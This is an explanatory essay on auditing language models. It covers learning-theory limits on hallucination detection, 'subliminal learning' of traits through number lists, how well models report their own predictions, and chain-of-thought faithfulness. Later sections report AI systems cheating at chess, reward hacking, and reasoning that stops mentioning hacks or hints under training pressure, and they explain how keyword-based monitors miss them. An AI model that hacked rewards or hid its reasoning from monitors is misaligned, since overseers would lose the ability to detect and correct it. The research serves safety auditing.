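A learner that uses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples can get stuck on a language that is too large. Suppose that A comes first and the target is E₅. No example will ever contradict A, so the learner never abandons it. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 6, the learner prints 7, which is not in E₅.

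Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by preferring smaller candidates. At step t, their method does the following:

1. Take the first t candidates and discard any that lacks one of the examples.
2. Of the rest, keep each candidate that lies inside every remaining candidate before it on the list. These are the critical candidates.
3. Print the first new string from the last critical candidate.

If the list is A, E₁, E₂ and so on, and the examples are the numbers from 1 to 6, the last critical candidate is E₅. The learner prints 8, which is valid whether the target is E₅, E₉ or A.

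The method works because only finitely many candidates come before K. If one of them lacks some string in K, it is eliminated when the opponent shows that string. Eventually, all the remaining candidates before K contain K, so K is critical from then on. Each critical candidate is contained in the one before it, so the last one is K or a subset of K, and every string in it is valid.

Step 2 compares infinite sets, which can't be done with a finite number of questions about individual strings. The full algorithm therefore compares candidates only on the first m possible strings and increases m until it finds something to print. As m grows, the last critical candidate can change only to an earlier one on the list, so the search must end. *GenLimitLib* (Li and Zhang, 2026) formalizes both versions of the proof in Lean.

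For a finite list of candidates, we can say in advance how many examples are enough to generate valid strings. Suppose any group of candidates that shares only finitely many strings shares at most 100. After 101 different examples, the candidates that still fit share at least those 101 strings, so they must share infinitely many, and the learner can safely print those. Identification has no such limit, even with two candidates. If one contains all strings and the other only even-length strings, the opponent can show even-length strings, which fit both, for as long as it likes.

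### Auditing a generator from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues used the same game to study auditing in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025). Let G be the set of strings a generator can produce. The generator is valid if every string in G is also in K; otherwise, it hallucinates. The auditor sees positive examples of K and can ask whether any given string is in G. After each example, it answers "valid" or "invalid", and it succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on.

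They proved that an auditor can do this for every generator exactly when a learner can identify the languages in the limit.

Suppose a generator can produce every positive integer, so G = A. It is valid only if the target is A. The opponent lists E₁ until the auditor answers "invalid", then shows 3 and continues with E₃ until the auditor answers "invalid" again, and so on. If the auditor ever settles on "valid", the opponent keeps listing the current Eₙ, and the auditor is wrong. Otherwise the target is A, and the auditor has wrongly answered "invalid" infinitely often. The auditor fails despite knowing exactly what the generator can produce, so an audit that has fully established a model's range of outputs may still be unable to judge whether those outputs are valid.

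In this collection, only generators that produce infinitely many odd numbers are hard to audit. A generator that produces only even numbers is valid for every target. If a generator produces the even numbers and 7, the auditor can answer "invalid" until 7 appears among the examples, and "valid" afterwards.

The proof of the theorem shows that a method for either task can be used to do the other. An auditor that has identified K can check more and more strings for one that is in G but not in K. Conversely, a learner could use a successful auditor to identify K by treating each candidate language as a generator. The examples would eventually rule out any candidate that lacks a string in K, and the auditor would rule out any candidate that contains a string outside K, so the first candidate left on the list would be K.

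With labeled negative examples, an auditor can succeed for every countable collection. The opponent must then list every possible string and label it as inside or outside K. The auditor answers "valid" until it sees a string that belongs to G but is labeled as outside K, which proves that G is invalid. If the target is E₅ and G = A, the label on 7 is enough. A "valid" answer always remains provisional because a later label could overturn it.

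Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models with human feedback. The support is limited because their proof assumes that every invalid string eventually appears with a correct label, while people can label only a tiny sample of a model's possible errors and sometimes make mistakes. The researchers leave open how many negative examples an auditor needs and whether the result holds when some labels are wrong.

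### Validity against breadth

The generator of even numbers is safe because it is narrow. If the target is A, it misses every odd number. A generator that covers all of A must eventually print 7, which would be an error if the target were E₅. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas showed that this conflict is general. According to the summary of their result in *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a generator can eventually cover all the unseen strings of its target without errors only for collections that meet Angluin's condition. Full breadth is therefore about as hard to achieve as identification.

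Partial breadth is easier. One can measure it by the share of the first n strings in K that the generator eventually prints, as n grows. *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) shows that this share can fall to zero for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) reports that a better algorithm reaches at least one half for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal about half of the strings before the generator prints them.

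A generator can cover half of a language and still leave large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei point out that it might neglect particular topics or styles. For some collections of languages, an opponent can force any generator that eventually stops making errors to produce almost nothing from longer and longer stretches of the target language. An auditor who samples only a model's output and finds no errors would not notice these gaps.

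Another way to give the generator more freedom is to let it make errors forever, but at a limited rate. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, define a generator's hallucination rate as the long-run share of steps at which its output is wrong. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages for which a generator can achieve that rate but no lower. For another collection, the opponent can prevent any generator from ever printing a correct string. These collections are uncountable, so at least some of their languages have no finite description. The results therefore do not imply that real language models have an unavoidable error rate.

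The definition is useful to an auditor because it counts steps rather than distinct strings. A generator that prints one correct string 90 times and ten different wrong strings once each has an error rate of 10%, even though ten of its eleven distinct strings are wrong.

A generator can also make few mistakes but make the last one very late. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, consider two candidates that share only finitely many strings. If they share a million, the opponent can show those first, and the generator can print shared strings without error until they run out. It must then choose a string that belongs to only one candidate, and the opponent can make the other candidate the target. The generator's only mistake then comes after a million correct outputs. In general, a generator can make at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidates, or nine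 with 1,000, but a long record without errors doesn't show that it has made its last one.

### Safe generation

A model can also produce valid but harmful text. Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026), in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, add a harmful language H to the game. The opponent gives labeled examples of both K and H, and the learner must print new strings that are in K but not in H. If no such strings exist, or only finitely many do, the learner must eventually signal that nothing is safe. They proved that this task is at least as hard as identification in general.

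The number example shows the difficulty. Suppose the learner knows that K is A, and that H is one of the original candidates. The odd numbers above 5 are safe if H is E₅, but nothing is safe if H is A. The opponent lists E₁ as harmful until the learner prints an odd number above 1, then moves to E₃ until the learner prints one above 3, and so on. If the learner ever stops printing safe numbers, it fails for the current Eₙ. If it never stops, every number turns out to be harmful, and the learner should have settled on the signal. Harmful examples do not solve this problem, because a string that has so far appeared only as permitted may later appear as harmful.

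If A were not a possible harmful language, the learner could generate safely by printing odd numbers above the largest harmful one it had seen. Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved more generally that safe generation is possible if every candidate for K has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for H. The learner can then assume a small permitted language and a large harmful one and still have something to print. In the number example, the hard part is recognizing that nothing is safe. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a model that avoids a clearly defined kind of harm, such as every string that contains the word "bomb".

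### Prompts, time and probability

The basic game has no prompts, but a real audit has to deal with them, since "Yes" may be a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extended their theorem to prompts that have arbitrarily long completions in every candidate language. Karbasi and colleagues considered only generation without prompts, though they expect their results to extend to prompted generation.

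The theorems also put no limit on how long success may take, so an auditor can't use them to decide how many tests to run. Anastasopoulos and colleagues note that even simple formal languages may require more examples than any computable bound. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) considers languages that each exclude only a finite set of strings. A generator can succeed on these in the limit, but for any fixed number of steps, the opponent can choose a target language that excludes everything the generator has printed.

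The formal setup also ignores probability, so a generator counts as hallucinating if it can produce one invalid string, however rarely. A standard language model gives every string some probability, so G would contain every string, and the answer would be "invalid" whenever any string was invalid.

A probability threshold avoids this and also removes the impossibility. Only finitely many strings are producible at threshold ε, so an auditor with the full list can answer "invalid" until every string on it has appeared among the examples. This eventually gives the right answer for any target, but it has little practical use because the auditor might wait indefinitely for someone else to write exactly the same response.

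### When a test is available

The difficulty disappears if the auditor has a membership test for K, because the auditor no longer has to learn anything about K. The auditor can test the strings in G one by one and answer "valid" until one fails. An auditor who relies only on these tests can check all of a finite G but can never be certain that an infinite G is valid. Membership tests exist for JSON syntax and for proofs in Lean, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to auditing those properties.

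A test shows only whether something has the property it checks for. Li and colleagues study a generator that must find valuable theorems, given a perfect proof checker and the existing literature as examples of value. The checker can prevent the generator from asserting anything false, but it cannot distinguish a valuable theorem from a trivial one. For example, the researchers used a short script to produce a machine-verified equation that involves the golden ratio and the Gamma and zeta functions but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

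They proved that the checker does not enlarge the range of collections for which a generator can eventually produce every unseen valuable theorem and nothing else. For one family of languages, they also calculated how much avoiding trivial theorems limits the share of valuable ones a generator can find. If the literature contains half of the valuable theorems, a generator that prints only finitely many trivial ones can be guaranteed to find at most a quarter of all valuable theorems. If it may print infinitely many, that limit rises to three quarters, even when the trivial share of its output shrinks toward zero.

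## Can text carry information that is not part of its meaning?

An oracle judges responses one at a time, so two models can pass every test and still differ in which valid responses they tend to choose. In 2025, researchers showed that such a difference can carry information, an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model began to name owls as its favorite animal. Researchers still disagree about how reliably the effect occurs, but it shows that an auditor can read every text a model writes and still miss something about the model.

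### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation, that told it to love owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers. A typical reply looked like "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every reply that did not fit a strict format, which left only numbers and separators.
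4. They fine-tuned the student on the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student about its favorite animal in many different wordings.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarizes the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Student models based on GPT-4.1 were trained on numbers from a teacher model with a favorite animal or tree, and they named that favorite over 60% of the time. A control student whose teacher had no favorite named it 12% of the time, so training on numbers alone was not enough to produce the change.

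Students picked up harmful behavior as well as harmless preferences. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened when a student trained on written solutions to math problems, despite the researchers keeping only correct solutions that looked harmless.

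The filters might have missed some subtle reference to the trait. Cloud and colleagues read many examples and asked language models to look for the trait, but neither method reliably detected it. Changing the student's base model gave better evidence. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model, but not students based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had some ordinary association with owls, another capable model should have picked it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI had developed both from the same partly trained model.

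### Two distributions over harmless numbers

Suppose two generators can write only 285 or 574. The neutral one picks each half the time, and the biased one picks 285 with probability 0.55. Both numbers are well-formed and harmless, so BEAVER, the search program that bounds how often a model passes a test, would give both generators a pass rate of 100%.

A single number reveals almost nothing about which generator wrote it, because 285 is only 1.1 times as likely to come from the biased one. The average evidence per number from the biased generator, on a logarithmic scale, is

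D = 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.5) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.5) ≈ 0.005.

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, and it is positive whenever they differ. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) uses it to prove that a biased teacher's data favor that teacher, on average, over neutral ones. After 10,000 numbers, the biased generator will have written 285 about 5,500 times, compared with about 5,000 times, give or take 50, for the neutral one. The evidence then adds up to about 50, which corresponds to odds of roughly 5 × 10²¹ to one.

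A language model can have such a bias because it uses the same parameters for owls and for numbers. An instruction about owls changes its activations, and the probability of every later token depends on them. But the extra 285s show only that the generators differ. Nobody could infer a preference for owls from the extra 285s without knowing how this model connects owls with numbers.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether number frequencies alone are enough to produce the effect. They counted how often a teacher began its replies with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The artificial lists kept 40 to 92% of the original effect in three small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in four OLMo models. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across replies sharply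 reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano, so in some models most of the information is in the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the output is about, if both started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let Δ_T be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how much each output changes with each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes a gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

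Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T, so Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The product is positive whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the outputs for the training prompts. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step, the student's step also moves the student toward that trait.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, p and q, and its number score is p + q and its owl score is p. Raising the teacher's p by 0.1 raises both scores by 0.1. Training a student to match the teacher's number score raises its p and q by 0.05 each, because both parameters affect that score equally, so its owl score also rises by 0.05. If the student's number score were instead q − p, training it to match the same rise would lower its p, and its owl score would fall. The argument therefore needs J to be the same for the teacher and the student, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives this from their shared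 starting parameters.

The theorem covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the theorem's result for later steps once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested many steps in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student, which started from the same parameters, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

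The student then classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Kitkana and Arora repeated the training but removed from each step any part that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well. The removed part was tiny because most steps were almost perpendicular to the direction that improves digit recognition, but it added up over the training run.

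The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for a first step toward the teacher, but it doesn't rule out transfer without one. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that a shared starting point is required, but Tang and colleagues found some transfer without it. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, 19% were, usually by a much smaller margin. These were small models, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that had also damaged the students' general language ability.

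### The challenge from low-rank training

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from a common shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. B has 4,000 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,000 columns, so at rank r = 8 they contain only 64,000 numbers between them. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections. Full fine-tuning changes W₀ itself.

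Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment on Qwen2.5-7B at different ranks. The table shows how often the students named the teacher's animal.

| LoRA rank | Cat (9.5% before training) | Owl (1.3% before training) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 18.6% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% |
| 16 | 29.8% | 17.3% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 16.1% |
| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

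The effect rose and then fell as LoRA rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. Students trained with Qwen's default prompt ("You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud ...") named cats 39.0% of the time when tested with the same prompt, 2.6% with an empty prompt, and 1.0% with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT. Most of the effect remained when the researchers switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen".

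Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no subliminal learning in three models under full fine-tuning. When it does occur, they attribute it to a single direction in the model's activations. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations along this direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model made it favor the animal, and removing it from the student eliminated more than half the effect. The direction affects both what a model says about animals and which numbers it picks. Models represent concepts differently, so the effect on numbers rarely carries over from one model to another.

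These results do not cover the original experiments on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, where the effect was strongest and most consistent. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that they could study only open-weight models. The digit experiment did not use LoRA, so the effect can't depend on LoRA in all neural networks.

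### Replies to the challenge

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, responded with experiments on the same Qwen model. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate, the size of each training step, at every rank. Feng reproduced their rise and fall with that rate, but not with the best rate for each rank. With 10,000 examples, the trait now transferred well at low ranks but did not transfer at all at the highest rank or with full fine-tuning, which needed more data. With 250,000 examples it transferred at every rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the number of examples grew to a million. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than two passes through 25,800 different ones.

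Two other studies found transfer under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues observed it in a small Pythia model. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used student models to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the students had been fully fine-tuned on a cat-loving teacher's output, the prompt "My favorite animal." produced cats 21 percentage points more often than it did with the original model.

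Calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" is therefore too strong, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is fragile. It depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and sometimes the exact prompt. A matching prompt is probably not always necessary, since Tang and colleagues found transfer in base models, which do not use system prompts.

Feng's experiments also show that an auditor who only counts a model's answers can miss the effect. In one fully fine-tuned student, the probability of "cat" rose steadily from the start, but for about a thousand training steps the student almost never produced "cat" when asked for its favorite animal. The sampling settings discarded unlikely tokens, so "cat" could not appear until its probability was high enough.

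### What the student learns

A student does not necessarily learn its teacher's attitude. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. These students named a cat as the animal they loved 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The numbers seem to have conveyed the topic without the attitude. The result was different for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite in 65% of answers if their teacher loved it and 3% if their teacher hated it.

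Skills can also transfer. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated requests. They removed anything that mentioned counting or spelling and trained a student on 11,000 of the remaining answers. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student that learned from the original model's answers scored 26.6%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, did not improve.

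In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each number, so they had more information than the text contained. Dubiński and colleagues do not claim to know how often any of this happens in commercial training, where the datasets are larger and more varied.

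### What this means for an audit

The number lists in these experiments have no second meaning for a reader. Someone who receives "285, 574, 384" learns nothing about owls, and an auditor can judge from the reply's content whether it is harmful. The problem arises when the replies become training data for another model, because an auditor could then approve every text and still miss a property of the distribution the texts came from.

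By comparing many of a model's texts with those of a neutral model, an auditor could find that the distributions differ, as in the example with two numbers, but not how the difference will affect a student. Cloud and colleagues conclude in the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, that safety evaluations may have to consider where a model and its training data came from. An auditor could use records of which teachers and students came from the same base model to identify where the risk of transfer is greatest.

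An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the student directly. Amjith and colleagues measured how strongly a student's LoRA correction pushed its activations toward each of 12,688 English words. The trait itself scored highest for 24 of 30 students and was in the top ten for the other six. The method worked even for colors, which had almost no effect on the generated images. It worked less well when the teacher hated the trait. The highest-scoring words were then negative ones such as "coward", and the trait never reached the top ten.

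## Can an auditor rely on what a model says about its own output?

An auditor who wants to know what a model's output means can also ask the model. The reply is a stated meaning, and how far the auditor can rely on it depends on what it describes. Suppose a model writes a few lines of C code that copy a password into a fixed-size block of memory. If the auditor asks about the code, the model might reply that it is valid C, that it uses this copying function because the function is fast, or that it is only a test case for a security tool. A compiler can check whether the code is valid. No similar check exists for the model's reason for using the function, so the auditor has to experiment on the model. Whether the code is a test case depends on what someone does with it, and the model may have no information about that.

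### Asking for a judgment and measuring one

Linguists find out which sentences are grammatical largely by asking speakers, and some researchers have tested models the same way. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with rare constructions, and concluded that it showed "a critical lack of understanding even of high-frequency words". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, objected that such a test measures both whether the model has learned a rule and whether it can report how the rule applies to a sentence in the prompt.

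An auditor can measure a model directly by giving it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" as the next word. The auditor can also ask the model by quoting the same words in a prompt, asking which word will probably come next, and comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the answer. A model that answered such questions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but its training doesn't guarantee this.

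Hu and Levy compared direct measurement with three ways of asking a model. They tested three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge single sentences, and choose the better sentence of a minimal pair. Direct measurement gave the best results almost every time. The models' answers agreed less with the direct measurements as the task and the wording moved further from predicting the next word.

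Word prediction is the clearest case, because the probabilities an auditor measures directly are the model's prediction. If a model gives "wings" a high probability after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", but a low probability when a prompt asks which word comes next, its answer to the prompt is wrong about how it would have continued the sentence.

Every model that did better than chance was more accurate when it saw both sentences of a pair than when it judged them one at a time. A general tendency to answer "Yes" could cause this. For example, a model might answer "Yes" with probability 0.9 when asked whether "Every child has studied" is a good sentence, and with probability 0.7 for "Every child have studied". It accepts both and is right about only one, although its probabilities rank the two correctly. Hu and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a model whose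 training text never contained the word "grammatical" could have learned the structure of English and still be unable to answer when asked whether a sentence is grammatical.

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's string probabilities correspond to what Chomsky called competence, and its answers to performance. Katzir rejects the distinction for models, arguing that a person can recover from a slip with more time, while a model's behavior directly reflects its competence and extra time does not help it. This argument is weaker now that models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reports on a study of GPT-5 and Gemini-3 by Google Research and the Technion. The models had stored 95 to 98% of the tested facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall a third. With it, they recovered up to 65% of the facts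 they could not recall directly. The study concerns facts, not grammar, but it supports Hu and Levy's main point that a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks the information.

The models Hu and Levy tested are old, and they tried only three prompt wordings, without worked examples. Newer models may well report their predictions more accurately. Repeating the comparison on commercial models is difficult because developers often withhold token probabilities. For example, OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one GPT-3.5 model.

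A model's right answers are more informative than its wrong ones, because it could hardly sort hundreds of new sentences correctly without some information about the rule. An auditor can also ask the model questions that no simple comparison of probabilities answers. Hu and Levy give the example of asking which of two sentences is more plausible in meaning but less well-formed.

### Training on the wrong reasons

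A reasoning model's chain of intermediate steps may not give its reasons for the answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", the symbols that a model writes, from "reasoning text", the same symbols as a reader of English understands them. The model computes each token in a separate cycle, and the tokens already written carry the state of the computation from one cycle to the next. They could do this even if what they encode for the model differs from what they mean to a reader.

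Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the steps matters. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a program can check every step. The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest value of

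f = g + h,

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the number of moves to the goal if there were no walls. If the start is cell (2, 2) and the goal is (5, 6), the neighboring cell (2, 3) has g = 1 and h = 3 + 3 = 6. The trace, a written record of the search, then contains the line "create 2 3 c1 c6". When the algorithm takes a cell off the list, it writes a similar line that starts with "close".

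The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with their solutions and no traces. They trained a second with the correct trace before each solution, and a third with swapped traces, so that each maze had its own solution but the trace of an unrelated maze. The table shows the share of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved.

| Test mazes | Solutions only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
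| Same type as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Many short dead ends | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |

Traces greatly raised accuracy on the first three types, but whether they described the right maze made little difference. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. In a second experiment, whose training mazes could contain loops, training on swapped traces gave 95.4% accuracy on the caves, compared with 62.1% for correct traces.

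Swapping a small share of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy unexpectedly recovered as the share grew. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that traces help by being consistent, whether or not they are correct.

Reinforcement learning improved the solutions without reliably improving the traces. For one model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on new mazes of that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

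One wrong step invalidates a whole trace, so some invalid traces may contain a single slip in an otherwise sound search. At five tokens per step, a 3,500-token trace has 700 steps, and a model that got each step right 99.9% of the time would write a fully valid trace only about half the time. On the type of maze it was trained on, the first model with correct traces reached 97.7% of its correct solutions through a fully valid trace. But slips cannot explain the success of the swapped traces, because those described the wrong maze throughout.

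These models were trained only on mazes. A model trained on ordinary text, where the steps of an argument usually bear on its conclusion, might make more use of the content of its reasoning steps. Valmeekam and colleagues found largely similar results when they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 on the same task, though they could not rule out effects of its earlier training. Better answers after a chain of reasoning therefore don't by themselves show that the chain gives the reasons for those answers.

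### Does the answer follow from the chain?

BEAVER, the search program that bounds how often a model's responses pass an oracle, can also measure whether a model's answers match its reasoning. Suresh and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task. They held each chain fixed and bounded the probability that the following answer would fail. As in their other tests, they counted an answer as risky if the bounds proved that its probability of failure was above 10%.

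For toxicity, a chain counted as safe if its last three paragraphs stated a refusal, and for code, if its last code block passed the oracle. The last column of the table covers all other chains, and its values for code follow from the published totals.

| Model | Task | Risky answers after a safe chain | Risky answers after other chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 6 of 103 (5.8%) | 232 of 397 (58%) |
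| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 9 of 301 (3.0%) | 101 of 199 (51%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 11 of 49 (22%) | 219 of 451 (49%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Insecure code | 80 of 164 (49%) | 285 of 336 (85%) |

A stated refusal is good evidence that the answer will not be toxic, but not a guarantee. BEAVER could certify as safe only 45 of the 103 answers that followed a refusal for the DeepSeek model, and 1 of the 301 for Qwen3. It could not decide most of the others because a refusal can be worded in so many ways that each wording is too improbable for the search to reach.

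In the code cases that Suresh and colleagues inspected, Qwen3's draft in the chain stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then supplied that line. The chain passed the oracle because it was incomplete, so the 49% figure for code need not mean that Qwen3 often drafted safe code and then wrote something else. An auditor who read only the chain would have missed the risk.

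The same prompt could lead to risky answers after some chains and safe ones after others. This happened for nine of the ten code prompts and seven of the ten toxicity prompts with the DeepSeek model, and for five code prompts and no toxicity prompts with Qwen3. Since the prompt and the weights stayed the same, the difference must come from the tokens in the chain. The chain therefore affects the answer, though not necessarily through what its words mean in English. For an oracle O and a prompt x, the overall chance of passing is an average over all possible chains c:

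P(O passes | x) = Σ_c P(c | x) × P(O passes | x, c).

An auditor who reads one chain learns about only one term of this sum.

### Influences that the chain leaves out

A model's written reasoning can omit something that changed its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), when the model switched its answer to match the hint, its reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average. The switch shows that the hint affected the answer, so reasoning that didn't mention using it was an incomplete explanation.

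Training can make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts in its written reasoning. Google analyzed a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate the effect of applying training directly to that reasoning. It was looking for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

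In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

The pressure seems to have changed the model's vocabulary more than how often it disclosed a hack. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the reasoning would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number mentioned would have fallen by only 10%. Detections by a monitor that searched for words like "hack" would then have fallen much more than detections by one that interpreted the meaning of the text.

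The lack of any mention of a hack in the reasoning also became weaker evidence that a solution wasn't one. If 10% of solutions were hacks and the reasoning never mentioned a hack where there was none, the share of hacks among solutions without a mention would have risen from 1.2% to 3.9%.

OpenAI had seen a similar effect in 2025. Naru News reports that when OpenAI penalized suspicious reasoning in training, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark did not yet exist.

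### When written reasoning is informative

Reading a model's reasoning still helps an auditor. *CoT Monitoring*, a study by OpenAI, used GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by a more advanced model during training. The monitor did much better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. For one hack, which ended a set of tests early so that they appeared to pass, Naru News reports detection rates of 95% with the reasoning and 60% without.

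Some of the chains in the OpenAI study explicitly stated a plan to subvert the task. If a model writes such a plan and then carries it out, the chain is strong evidence about what happened, because the plan and the action would rarely match by chance. A chain that mentions no plan is much weaker evidence that there was none, as the experiments with hints and penalties show.

A chain of thought is more likely to be informative if the model cannot do the task without it. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. But in a long calculation, it may have to write down an intermediate result to use it later, and a reader can then see it too.

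Experiments that alter the steps give some support to this argument. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) altered the reasoning of 13 models on math problems. Adding arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, while adding unnecessary steps reduced it by at most 6%. Small models therefore used the content of the steps, unlike the maze models that had learned from swapped traces. Larger models lost less accuracy to arithmetic errors. They may have corrected the errors, or they may have depended less on the steps. In the second case, the steps would also reveal less about how the models reached their answers.

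An auditor can run a similar test on the model being audited by changing an intermediate result in its chain of reasoning. If the answer changes as the new result implies, the model is using that step. If the answer stays the same, the auditor should not treat the step as a reason for it.

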